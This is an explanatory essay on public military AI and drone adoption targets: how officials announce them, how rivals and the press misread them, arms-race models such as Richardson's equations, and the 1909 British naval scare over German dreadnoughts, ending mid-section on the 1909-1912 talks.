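# Military AI adoption targets and arms races: announced numbers, rival readings and transparency measures

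## What military AI targets are and who they are for

A military AI adoption target is a public goal, usually with a date, for how much artificial intelligence or autonomy an armed force will have. The United States promised thousands of drones by August 2025 under a programme called Replicator, and the Pentagon, its defence department, has since set goals of 300,000 drones and three million AI users. China has set 2027, 2035 and 2049 as target years for modernising its forces. Smaller states also publish such goals, often for domestic reasons, such as to hurry a ministry's own officials or to show parliament where the money goes.

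Rivals read the numbers anyway, which is why targets matter to the study of arms races. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the second may arm in turn even though neither wants a war. Threat inflation means overstating or overestimating a danger relative to the available evidence, for instance by counting an announced force as if it already existed. A confidence-building measure is an agreed step that reduces misreading between rivals without necessarily limiting weapons, such as advance notice of an exercise, an invitation to observers or an exchange of data.

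A target is evidence only of what a government announced. Claims about what the government later delivered, or what its rivals believed in the meantime, need separate evidence.

### Uncrewed, autonomous and AI-enabled

The British Army (2023), in its published approach to AI, defines it broadly as "Machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially those that learn from data how to do them. The Estonian Ministry of Defence, in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* (2025), distinguishes automation, which carries out set tasks within predefined rules, from AI systems, which can to some degree learn and adapt. Neither definition mentions weapons, and much military AI has no direct connection with them. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists logistics, intelligence analysis and cyber operations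 among the uses.

Official announcements tend to conflate the terms "uncrewed", "autonomous" and "AI-enabled". An uncrewed system is a vehicle or aircraft with no person aboard, whether a remote operator or software steers it. An autonomous system carries out a task, such as navigation or target selection, without a person directing each step. An AI-enabled system uses AI for some part of its work, and may have a crew or consist only of software in a headquarters. A drone whose pilot flies it by watching its camera feed is uncrewed, but may have no autonomy or AI. The Estonian ministry describes lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that make critical decisions, such as selecting and engaging a target, on pre-programmed criteria and at least partly without human intervention at that moment. By that description, a weapon could be autonomous without using machine learning. The ministry adds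 that there is no consensus on a precise definition.

American policy on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and British policy for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Both phrases concern how much say people keep over violence, not how much of a military force is autonomous.

Spending announcements show the difference. In June 2025 Britain published its Strategic Defence Review, which put drones and AI at the centre of the army's future. John Healey, then defence secretary, tried the technology at the army's site in Warminster. Forces News, a broadcaster for the British armed forces, reported that he steered both a first-person-view drone and a remote-controlled ground vehicle himself. A year later the UK government set out funding for the review's ideas in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026).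 The plan's foreword promises over £5 billion for "advanced uncrewed systems", while its executive summary promises over £5 billion for "autonomous systems". When the new defence secretary, Dan Jarvis, presented the plan to Parliament, he described the £5 billion as the country's largest ever investment in "drone warfare", according to the UK government's text of his statement.

The same plan also names AI programmes totalling £300 million over four years: £100 million for a rapid-delivery taskforce, £100 million for a project on advanced AI, £80 million for software to help land commanders and £20 million for sifting underwater surveillance data. The government notes that bigger programmes also include AI, so £300 million is a minimum. Still, a reader could use this one document to defend either £300 million or £5 billion as Britain's spending on military AI.

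### Five kinds of target

A military AI adoption target can be a share of a force or budget, a quantity of equipment, a number of users, a speed of adoption, or only a date by which a capability should exist.

**Shares** are the easiest targets to misread, because a percentage means little without the total it is taken from. Estonia's strategy assigns AI 30 to 50 per cent of the annual research and development budget in the national defence development plan. Breaking Defense's *Estonia pledges major investments in military AI* calls that budget "admittedly modest". The ministry's main priority is conventional firepower, and its plan for 2025 to 2028 puts €1.55 billion of €5.3 billion into ammunition.

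Britain's best-known shares come from the Strategic Defence Review, which, in the wording that Airforce Technology quotes, judged that a "20-40-40" mix "is likely to be necessary" for land warfare. Crewed platforms would make up 20 per cent and would control the 40 per cent that are "reusable" platforms, such as drones that survive repeated missions. The last 40 per cent would be "consumables", which include rockets, missiles and ordinary artillery shells as well as one-way attack drones. It is not obvious what the percentages are shares of, and later accounts use different totals. Forces News' *What 20-40-40 means and how it will transform Army's combat effectiveness* gives shares of "combat capability", and the UK Defence Journal gives shares of the army's "fighting power".

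According to Fiorenza, in *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation*, General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, wanted half of spending to go to the crewed 20 per cent and half to consumables and "attritable" systems, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. An army that met the 20-40-40 target exactly would therefore still spend half its money on crewed equipment. Forces News described the expendable 40 per cent as "largely autonomous" and did not mention that it includes shells. A reader who adds the two 40 per cent shares together could wrongly conclude that the review proposed an army that is four-fifths robotic.

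A target stated as a **quantity** can look firmer than it is. Alongside the investment plan, the UK government announced that "up to 24" autonomous armed drones would be operational by 2030, flying with the army's Apache helicopters. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so a dozen aircraft would satisfy the wording.

**User numbers**, of which the Pentagon's three million is the prominent example, count people rather than machines. Such a figure alone does not show what the users do with the software or how often they use it.

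**Speed** targets concern how long a project takes to reach soldiers. Britain's Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) is to work in sprints of six to nine months on problems such as automated planning and drone swarms.

**Dates** are the most common kind of target and the easiest to meet on paper, because much depends on what must exist by then. The British Army (2022) aimed to have viable robotic and autonomous systems in its light brigade combat team by 2025 and to spread them widely through the division by 2035. In its 2023 document, the Army aimed to be "AI-ready by April 2024", six months after publication. Readiness meant having usable data, trained people and working procedures, and did not require any weapon. Estonia wants its defence institutions to be capable of "systematic AI adoption" by 2030.

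The Digital Targeting Web is a British network meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons, and its target date can be read in more than one way. Matthew Savill notes, in a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI titled *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, that the review called for the network to be in place "in 2027". The investment plan schedules its full operating capability for 2030 to 2035. The two statements are compatible, because a network can be in place long before it is complete. In 2027, an official could therefore declare the target met while a critic looking at the same equipment called it missed.

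Goals for military effect often accompany adoption targets but should be treated separately. The UK government promised to make the army ten times more lethal over ten years. Savill asks what that means, and how it fits with Walker's earlier ambition to double the army's combat power by 2027 and double it again by 2030. An example from Walker's speech, reported by Fiorenza, may hint at the meaning. A helicopter mission carries 16 "stowed kills", roughly the number of targets its weapons could destroy. Two more helicopters would raise that to 32. Drones bought for the same money would raise it to more than 200, over twelve times the original figure, and could strike from three times the distance. These figures count what a force carries when it sets out, before any losses to jamming or enemy fire. Walker offered the example as an illustration, not as the official measure, so a foreign analyst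 has very little evidence for judging whether there is a real plan behind the tenfold promise.

### Who the numbers are for

The first audience is usually the state's own bureaucracy. Estonia's ministry says its strategy exists to guide the institutions under it, which had reason to need guidance. RAND's *Small State, Digital Giant* reports a relatively low level of AI expertise there and cites analysts who think the Estonian military is sceptical of new technology. A published number gives reformers something to hold their colleagues to. Savill makes a similar point in criticising the British review, arguing that without specific benchmarks there is "significant wriggle room" and the ministry could relabel existing projects as transformation.

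Legislatures want to see what they are paying for. The British government says its investment plan should show Parliament, the public and industry how it is spending the increased defence budget. The defence ministry must also report progress to Parliament every year, with the first report due by July 2027. For observers abroad, these reports are among the more useful features of the British case because they should allow a regular public comparison of what was announced with what was delivered.

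Companies look for orders. Shortly before the plan appeared, City AM's *UK defence chief* reported a survey by the industry association techUK in which 73 per cent of defence technology firms said market conditions had worsened since the review. Nearly nine in ten had seen funding delayed or cut. A minister facing those firms has a strong reason to announce a large round sum.

Allies are a fourth audience. The Estonian ministry calls defence AI "to an extent, an obligation", because Estonian forces must be able to work with the countries that would come to their aid. The British government presented its lethality goal as "leading the way in NATO" and wanted to publish the investment plan before the alliance's 2026 summit. Allies can also signal to each other without committing money, as Estonia and Finland did in a 2026 memorandum on military AI, according to Nordic Defence Sector.

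Governments rarely name rivals among the intended readers of their military AI targets. The British Army wrote that its 2023 document "signals to defence, allies, industry, academia" and partners across government how the army is changing. The list omits adversaries, although in the same document the army cites their heavy investment in AI as a reason for haste and hopes to make decisions faster than they do. But foreign governments can read any figure that a government publishes for its parliament. Major General Olly Brown told companies at an army exhibition on Salisbury Plain that the army had to be ready to "destroy a Russian warfighting enterprise" and could not do so without them. The UK Defence Journal published this pitch to suppliers online, where anyone could read it.

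States do read each other in this way. The Estonian strategy cites two 2014 Russian documents on military robotics up to 2025 and 2030 to explain why Estonia must hurry. Clapp's briefing repeats a Russian aim of automating 30 per cent of military equipment by 2025, under a heading about a "global AI arms race". Sometimes a government even wants its rival to pay attention. Estonia hopes that AI will strengthen deterrence, which works only if the opponent knows about the capability.

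Foreign readers see the headline figure without the information needed to put it in proportion. Estonia has made its figure of 30 to 50 per cent public, but not the implementation plan that sets out the priority activities. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a target will outlast the people who announced it. In the UK, Healey resigned in June 2026, complaining that the government would not spend enough on defence, according to *Self-flying jets, drones, no-crew subs* (2026), an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post. By September, the prime minister had also gone, as had Jarvis, whose name is under the UK plan's foreword (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). A foreign analyst could reasonably have predicted in July that the plan would collapse, but *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports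 that the new government committed to its ambition even more strongly.

### Germany's thirty tools

A figure can also change as it is reported, without a rival or ill will. On 10 September 2026 Reuters reported on the business daily Handelsblatt's interview with Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the German military's cyber command. The Straits Times' version, *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026), describes a competition in which the military was evaluating 30 AI tools for speeding up battlefield decisions and aimed to deploy "such a system", in the singular, from 2027. Daum was "optimistic" about having a prototype in the second quarter of that year, and full implementation would follow in 2028.

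Less than half an hour later, a Pakistani newspaper, The News International, published its own version online. *AI on battlefield* (2026) announced in its headline that Germany was "to deploy 30 AI tools in military from 2027" and repeated the claim in its opening sentence, although the 30 tools were only candidates. The second sentence did mention that the decision would depend on evaluation, and the article quoted Daum's remark about a prototype word for word, so a careful reader could have noticed the discrepancy. The article also dropped smaller qualifications. Reuters had called Maven, an American system for analysing battlefield data, the "best-known" tool of its kind, but The News International called it the best. Daum had ruled out buying Maven "for now", and the article omitted those two words.

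A reader who saw only the headline would have believed that Germany would have thirty AI tools in service from 2027, whereas Daum hoped to have one prototype that year. The mistake did no visible harm, and anyone could correct it by opening the other article.

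## How an announced target can raise a rival's spending

A misread target starts to affect an arms race when a foreign government spends money because of it. Suppose state A announces a target for military drones. Analysts in state B judge how seriously to take it, and B's government decides whether to start its own programme. If it does, A's analysts have to judge that programme in the same way. Political scientists have studied each of these steps, but they disagree about the most basic question, whether B should respond at all.

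### Spirals and failed deterrence

In a 1976 book, the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out two opposed accounts of how rivals end up in conflict. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* summarises them for students. In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, expecting better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened and more aggressive. The first state concludes that it was too mild and makes harsher threats. Each side's response gives the other a reason to arm further, and even states with only minor differences can end up at war. Under this model, conciliation is the better policy.

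In the deterrence model, trouble starts when a state makes concessions to a rival. The rival thinks it has frightened the state, so it demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival does not believe the warning and goes too far. Under this model, states should therefore be unyielding. B will make itself less safe by building a matching drone programme if the spiral model fits A and B, or by ignoring A's build-up if the deterrence model fits.

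According to the MIT handout, firmness is safest against a state that has aggressive aims and knows it, because such a state treats any concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that does not think of itself as one. The choice also depends on how strong the other state is, whether its demands are legitimate, and whether what it gains now would help it take more later. A drone target does not answer any of these questions. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argued that even a state's actions seldom reveal its motives, since fear and ambition can produce the same behaviour. Western leaders took North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Jervis wrote that it now seems clear Stalin approved the attack only because he was convinced the United States would not resist.

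One of the handout's explanations for spirals is that policymakers underestimate how threatening their own conduct looks and assume the other side knows they mean no harm. This applies closely to published targets. An official who sets a target to speed up a slow procurement office knows that this was its purpose, and may see a rival's matching programme as unprovoked hostility.

Better understanding would not always help. Jervis described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but cannot have it at the same time, for instance because each feels secure only with the larger army. Some AI goals create the same problem. For example, the British Army hopes to make decisions faster than its adversaries, but an adversary with the same goal could succeed only if the British Army failed.

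### What kind of signal a target sends

B's analysts also need to know whether A means what it has announced. A statement is cheap talk if its maker suffers no penalty when it proves false. A costly signal is a statement or act that would leave a state worse off if it lacked the stated intention or ability, so a rival can learn from it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a domestic audience that will punish them if they don't follow through, or sink costs by paying in advance for something like a troop mobilisation. In Fearon's game models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

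A newly announced target is only weak evidence that a government will follow through, because the money is spent later, through budgets and contracts. Whether the target commits the government depends on who will notice a failure and what they can do about it. Britain's annual reports to Parliament should give critics a regular chance to point out missed targets, but almost any number of drones would meet a target of "up to 24", and the two defence secretaries who launched the British plans are no longer in the post to answer for a failure.

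Buying the drones sends a stronger signal, though not a perfectly clear one. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that military mobilisation combines two effects that Fearon separated. The state pays for it whatever happens, and it improves the state's chances if war comes. In Slantchev's model, bluffing becomes possible again. Drone purchases resemble mobilisation in both respects, although they take years and Slantchev was writing about crises.

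Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more kinds of cost: installment costs, which are incurred over time, and reducible costs, which are incurred at the start but shrink later. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI in a 2023 brief, with military AI and autonomy as one of three case studies. The brief's examples of tying hands include unilateral policy statements on AI and public commitments to test models. Investment in test ranges would be a sunk cost, long-term verification of AI systems would be an installment cost, and investment in interpretable models would be a reducible cost.

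If a policy statement can commit a government to a course of action, a published target could too. But CSET's examples are mostly promises of safety or restraint, which would reassure a rival that believed them. With an arming target, the more convincingly A shows that it will build the drones, the more B has to worry about. CSET also warns that governments sometimes send costly signals unintentionally, and that officials can misread signals when they lack the context to judge a capability. Private companies further complicate signaling because they lead much of the innovation in AI and may have interests that conflict with those of their home governments.

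### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that became standard:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the level of A's arms and y the level of B's, measured in money or weapons. In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, and *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, a mathematical paper, describes k as a measure of fear. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows this growth because the more arms A has, the harder it is to add more. The constant g stands for grievance, a push to arm that would remain even if B had no weapons. The second equation describes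 B in the same way.

Suppose the two states are alike, with illustrative values of a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 10. Arms stop growing when dx/dt is zero. Since x and y are equal, that happens when x = g/(a − k), so each side settles at 10/0.5, or 20.

Suppose each side reacts to a figure 50 per cent above the other's real force, perhaps because its analysts count announced drones as if they already existed. The reaction term becomes 0.5 × 1.5y, so k is effectively 0.75, and each side settles at 10/0.25, or 40. The 50 per cent error has doubled both forces, and larger errors have much larger effects.

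| How far each side overstates the other's force | Effective k | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5 | 20 |
| 25 per cent | 0.625 | about 27 |
| 50 per cent | 0.75 | 40 |
| 75 per cent | 0.875 | 80 |
| 90 per cent | 0.95 | 200 |
| 100 per cent | 1 | no resting point |

When the overestimate is 100 per cent, fear fully offsets the brake on spending, and each side adds 10 in every period indefinitely. With a larger overestimate, growth becomes exponential, which Richardson thought could lead to war, though Smith notes that it could also lead to bankruptcy. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, some American forecasts of the Soviet missile force were in fact too high by much more than 100 per cent.

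One side's error can affect both sides. If only A overstates its rival's force by 50 per cent, A settles at 28 and B at 24, so B ends up with more weapons than before even though it judged A correctly. If each side instead imagines a fixed 10 extra units that the other does not have, this adds 5 to the constant term and each side settles at 30. A fixed error cannot set off endless growth, as a proportional one can. In the model, a single inflated target is therefore less dangerous than a habit of overstating whatever the rival has.

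Richardson said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They contain no strategy and no decision to go to war. Their symbols are also open to interpretation. Smith points out that *a* could stand for economic exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a state moves towards a force size it has already chosen. The arithmetic shows how an overstatement could affect both rivals' spending, but evidence is needed to tell whether real governments behave this way.

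### Responding to a target one doubts

B can have reason to act on A's target even if it doubts that A will meet it. Suppose B would have to spend 10 to prepare for A's new drones, but would lose 200 if it faced them unprepared. If the probability that the drones will exist is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of 200p. This exceeds the 10 spent on preparing once p is above 5 per cent. In general, if B would spend C to prepare and lose L if unprepared, preparing is worthwhile once the probability exceeds C/L.

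By this rule, an analyst who thinks the target has a 10 per cent chance of being met should recommend the same purchase as one who thinks the chance is 90 per cent. A Chinese planner could have doubted most of what the Pentagon said about Replicator and still asked for money to counter the programme. An outsider therefore could not infer from the purchase that the planner had believed the announcement.

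The rule often makes preparation look better than it is, because it assumes that preparing removes the whole loss. If preparing would prevent only half of it, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. The rule also ignores A's response. If B's preparations lead A to arm further, and that costs B another 10, this correction alone also raises the threshold to 10 per cent. Both corrections together raise it to 20 per cent. Believers in the spiral model think that governments tend to leave the rival's response out of the calculation. Believers in the deterrence model would argue that preparing may make A give up, which would lower the threshold.

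### Five tests of a target

A foreign analyst can narrow the range of plausible probabilities by checking how a target defines its terms, what total it refers to, where the count starts, whether it has funding and whether anyone will publish the results. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request for drones shows how much these checks can change a headline figure.

The definition comes first because without one almost anything can count. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object that most critiques address "AI" in general, although the term covers many types of system. "Drone" spending can be nearly as vague. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down a $53.6 billion request for the Drone Dominance initiative. Only $16.9 billion is for buying uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion is for defences against them, $13.5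 billion for supplying forces under threat, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and staff. Counting the whole sum as drone purchases would overstate them more than threefold.

The total is clearer for the American request than for Britain's 20-40-40 mix. The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion altogether, and $53.6 billion is under 4 per cent of that.

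A large increase may also partly reflect a low starting point. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had in the current year. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, an American military news site, that the new figure "consolidates" all the department's work on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. The old figure covered one small office, so much of the apparent growth may come from moving existing programmes under a new heading.

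An announced plan becomes a programme only if it is funded. The administration wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party pass budget measures in the Senate with a simple majority. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in October 2026 that about $50 billion of reconciliation money would support autonomous and robotic systems, which Oliverio treats as separate from the $53.6 billion. By November the full request looked unlikely to pass, according to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026). Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's defence bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The categories may not match exactly, but the gap between the request and the bill is too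 wide to be explained by labelling alone.

Even so, a rival could not safely assume that the rest of the plan would not go ahead. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department would make trade-offs against "exquisite" weapons, meaning expensive traditional ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

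A public count of deliveries lets outsiders compare them with the announced target. Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", rising to millions later. Unless someone regularly publishes deliveries by type, foreign analysts have to guess how many of these systems exist.

A target can fail most of these tests and still have a better than 5 per cent chance of being met. The tests are therefore more useful for deciding how large a response should be than for deciding whether to respond. In Richardson's terms, they bring k closer to its true value, and the worked example suggests this matters most when errors are already large.

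### Do rivals' budgets respond to each other?

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. He found exponential growth and took it as support for the equations, although he noted that other wars had no arms race before them. But Smith explains that other causes can produce the same curve. Each country's arms industry could have driven its spending up without any reaction to the other side, or both countries could have been responding to a third.

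Later researchers tried to estimate the equations by checking whether one country's spending rises after its rival's. Smith concludes that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of stable relationships. Results change with the exchange rate, the measure of arms and the other variables in the equation, so a researcher can keep adjusting the model until it confirms what he or she already thought.

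India and Pakistan look like the best case for Richardson's model. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a stable pattern of action and reaction better than most, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, around the time both countries went nuclear. *Rivalry Dynamics*, a more recent study covering 1972 to 2020, finds that the opponent's spending raises a country's military budget, while its own spending in the previous year lowers it. These results match Richardson's fear and fatigue terms, but the data span the apparent break, so they may average two different periods. Dunne, using data from many countries, concludes that even between hostile powers military spending may depend on their whole relationship and on other countries in the region, rather than simply on action and reaction.

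Some scholars reject the action-reaction account. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, a German peace researcher, who called it "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Senghaas thought national armaments policy follows internal imperatives, and cited research on the histories of particular weapons. On this view, A's drone target would have little effect on B's budget, whatever B's officials said about it.

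The American budget of 2026 offers some support for Senghaas. The Senate bill adds $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group but about $4.1 billion for 25 extra F-35s, which are crewed fighter jets. It also spreads its drone money across the military services. When President Trump appealed for the extra $350 billion in November, he told Republicans that they had to deliver for the armed forces because Democrats never would. Yet the bill's summary also refers to "growing threats from increasingly aligned adversaries", and rivals can influence the size of a budget while domestic bargaining decides what is in it. The statistical studies are of limited help on AI targets because they mostly use total military spending, in which a response to one drone programme would be hard to detect.

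### Is there an AI arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the military analyst Paul Scharre (2021) argues that "arms race" is the wrong term. He describes AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He applies a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which an arms race requires two or more comparable rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their competition. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military research and development on AI in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition", which the organisation best able to absorb the technology would win.

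The United States in 2026 meets Wallace's test if measured by the Pentagon's announced request, but not by the money in the Senate bill. Bloomberg Government put the request 42 per cent above the current year's budget, far beyond the threshold. The Senate bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion. Bloomberg's figures imply a current budget of about $1.06 trillion, so the bill would bring growth of roughly 4 per cent before inflation, provided that the two totals cover the same things. World military spending does not meet the test either. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* reports a rise of 41 per cent over ten years, to $2.88 trillion in 2025, which is about 3.5 per cent a year.

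However, AI's share of a budget may not be the right measure. In the same commentary, Nimra Javed argues that software which finds targets faster creates demand for more weapons to hit them. The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, using AI-supported systems to sift data, and the US Navy then sought a 1,200 per cent increase in Tomahawk missile production. Javed concedes there is no evidence that the software caused the higher demand. If software does have this effect, an AI competition would largely raise spending on missiles, which Scharre's percentage leaves out. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complains more broadly that an AI race can be measured in so many ways that a careful selection of measures can support any story.

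Recent critics go further than Scharre and attack the idea of a race as well as the word "arms". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last. When the American company OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last, as with stealth aircraft, where the advantage depends on factories and manufacturing skill. An announced target alone reveals much less than a working model, so it should help a rival's engineers less, even if it alarms the rival's government just as much.

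Arbel and Tokson also think that talk of a race can create one, because each side takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. Officials have used such language. In January 2026, Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American military "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame. Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) says the race metaphor harms countries other than the United States and China because it makes their own interests in AI look like a matter of choosing sides. None of this shows that the rhetoric has raised anyone's spending. That would require evidence of what rival governments believed and how they changed their budgets in response.

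Scharre thought the competition could do harm, and preferred to call it a security dilemma. His main worries were that armies would hand more decisions to machines to keep up with each other, and that they would cut short their testing. His example of shortened testing was a programme that didn't involve AI, the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under time pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

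## The German Navy Laws and the missile gap: two earlier arms scares

Two older arms competitions offer better evidence of what governments believed about each other, because historians can now read many of the secret files. Before the First World War, Germany wrote the size of its future battle fleet into law and paid for the ships. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of nuclear-capable intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) when the Soviet Union had almost none. Britain overestimated the German fleet and the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force, but the American error was many times larger.

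### A fleet fixed by law

Between 1898 and 1912 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed five Navy Laws drawn up under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy minister. The 1898 law set the fleet at 19 battleships and required the navy to replace each one after 25 years. The 1900 law doubled the number to 38. In 1906 the Reichstag raised the number of large cruisers from 14 to 20. In 1908 it cut a battleship's service life to 20 years, so replacements came due sooner and the navy could start four large ships a year until 1911. The 1912 law added three more battleships.

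These laws specified the types of ship, the total and the timetable, which was most of what a foreign analyst needed to know about the target. Tirpitz had also tied Germany's hands, in Fearon's sense. The Reichstag still had to vote the money each year, but a majority that wanted fewer ships would have had to go back on its own law.

According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Britain's Naval Intelligence Department followed the programme through German legislation, Reichstag debates and shipbuilding magazines, then sent the naval attaché in Berlin to visit the shipyards and check. British officials had good reason to believe the published schedule, since the German navy normally kept to it. Even so, Germany became their main concern only in the years after the 1906 and 1908 laws, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain,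 1898-1912*. By then, Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet and Britain had changed its diplomatic alignments.

### Seventeen dreadnoughts, or ten

In the autumn of 1908 the British learned that Germany was ahead of its timetable. A Berlin newspaper reported on 13 October that the navy had already assigned two battleships that it was not due to order until April 1909. Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché, confirmed the story. In late February 1909, Trevor Dawson of the arms firm Vickers, who gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, travelled to the Schichau shipyard in Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out on the sea ice in front of it and saw that workers had begun the keel of a large battleship.

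The Admiralty combined this news with its estimates of German shipbuilding capacity. In 1906 Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, had estimated that six yards could each finish a battleship in two years if told to hurry. Captain Edmond Slade, the head of naval intelligence, concluded in July 1908 that Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty put Britain's own maximum at six. If Slade was right, Germany could finish early any ship it started early, and might be preparing others in secret.

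The scare concerned dreadnoughts, the large modern type named after HMS Dreadnought, and the faster battlecruisers. British planners had assumed that Germany would have no more than 13 of these ships by the spring of 1912. Ministers now feared it would have 17 and thought 21 possible, when Britain would have 18. Seligmann notes that Germany actually had 10 and did not reach 21 until after war broke out in 1914.

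The main feared figure was therefore 70 per cent too high and the worst case 110 per cent too high. An analyst who trusted the published programme's original figure of 13 would also have overestimated the fleet, by three ships.

At the end of March 1909, Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had done so to get a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after 1 April. Neither ship entered service ahead of time. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because the navy made hasty design changes and partly because the armour plate suppliers, who had a monopoly, delivered late. British intelligence had detailed reports on Germany's excellent yards and gun factories but seems to have known little about these delays.

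The Admiralty had also heard a harmless explanation for the early shipbuilding months before the panic. Dumas later wrote that in August 1908 he had told the Admiralty that the Germans were starting ships early to keep dockyard workers employed during a slump. That same month Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, passed a similar account to his minister, Reginald McKenna. By the following spring the navy's leaders were treating the early start as a possible bid to overtake Britain.

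Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. The public then demanded eight more with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The 1909 programme came to six battleships and two battlecruisers (Ross 2004, *Dreadnought*).

### Did the Admiralty believe its own figures?

The chancellor, David Lloyd George, opposed the extra spending and dismissed the reports of secret building as "contractors' gossip". Some historians have been nearly as sceptical. Seligmann quotes Nicholas Lambert's general view that the pre-war Admiralty exploited public fears of Germany for political and budgetary advantage. Arms firms stood to gain as well. In June 1912 The Economist argued that an annual panic now contributed to the armaments trade's success. H. H. Mulliner, one of the men who warned the government about the German arms maker Krupp, managed a British gun factory.

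Seligmann's case for the Admiralty's sincerity is strong. McKenna was a strict economiser when he took the job, and he risked his career by demanding eight ships. The junior admirals on the navy's board threatened to resign together, and one of them gave the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague he had no reason to mislead. An internal handbook of 1913 still listed the two ships as early orders. The Admiralty also distrusted Mulliner and asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Seligmann concedes, however, that the Admiralty put the worst possible interpretation on everything it heard.

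Officials who believed the scare could still have used it to get ships they wanted anyway. The argument inside the government was over how many to build. Fisher wrote that the navy would not accept four, and the Admiralty asked for six before it asked for eight. The scare therefore probably accounts for between two and four of the eight ships. Even without any secret German building, Britain had a reason to order more ships if its navy wanted a clear lead. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 14 July 1909 vol 7 c2018* (1909), McKenna told Parliament that since 1905 each country had provided for 12 battleships, while Germany had provided for five armoured cruisers to Britain's four.

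### The talks of 1909 to 1912

If Britain and Germany had agreed to inspect each other's shipyards, they might have settled the argument about the two early ships. Heath had applied to visit the Schichau yard in August 1908 and again in early 1909. The Germans refused both times, and he concluded that they were hiding something.

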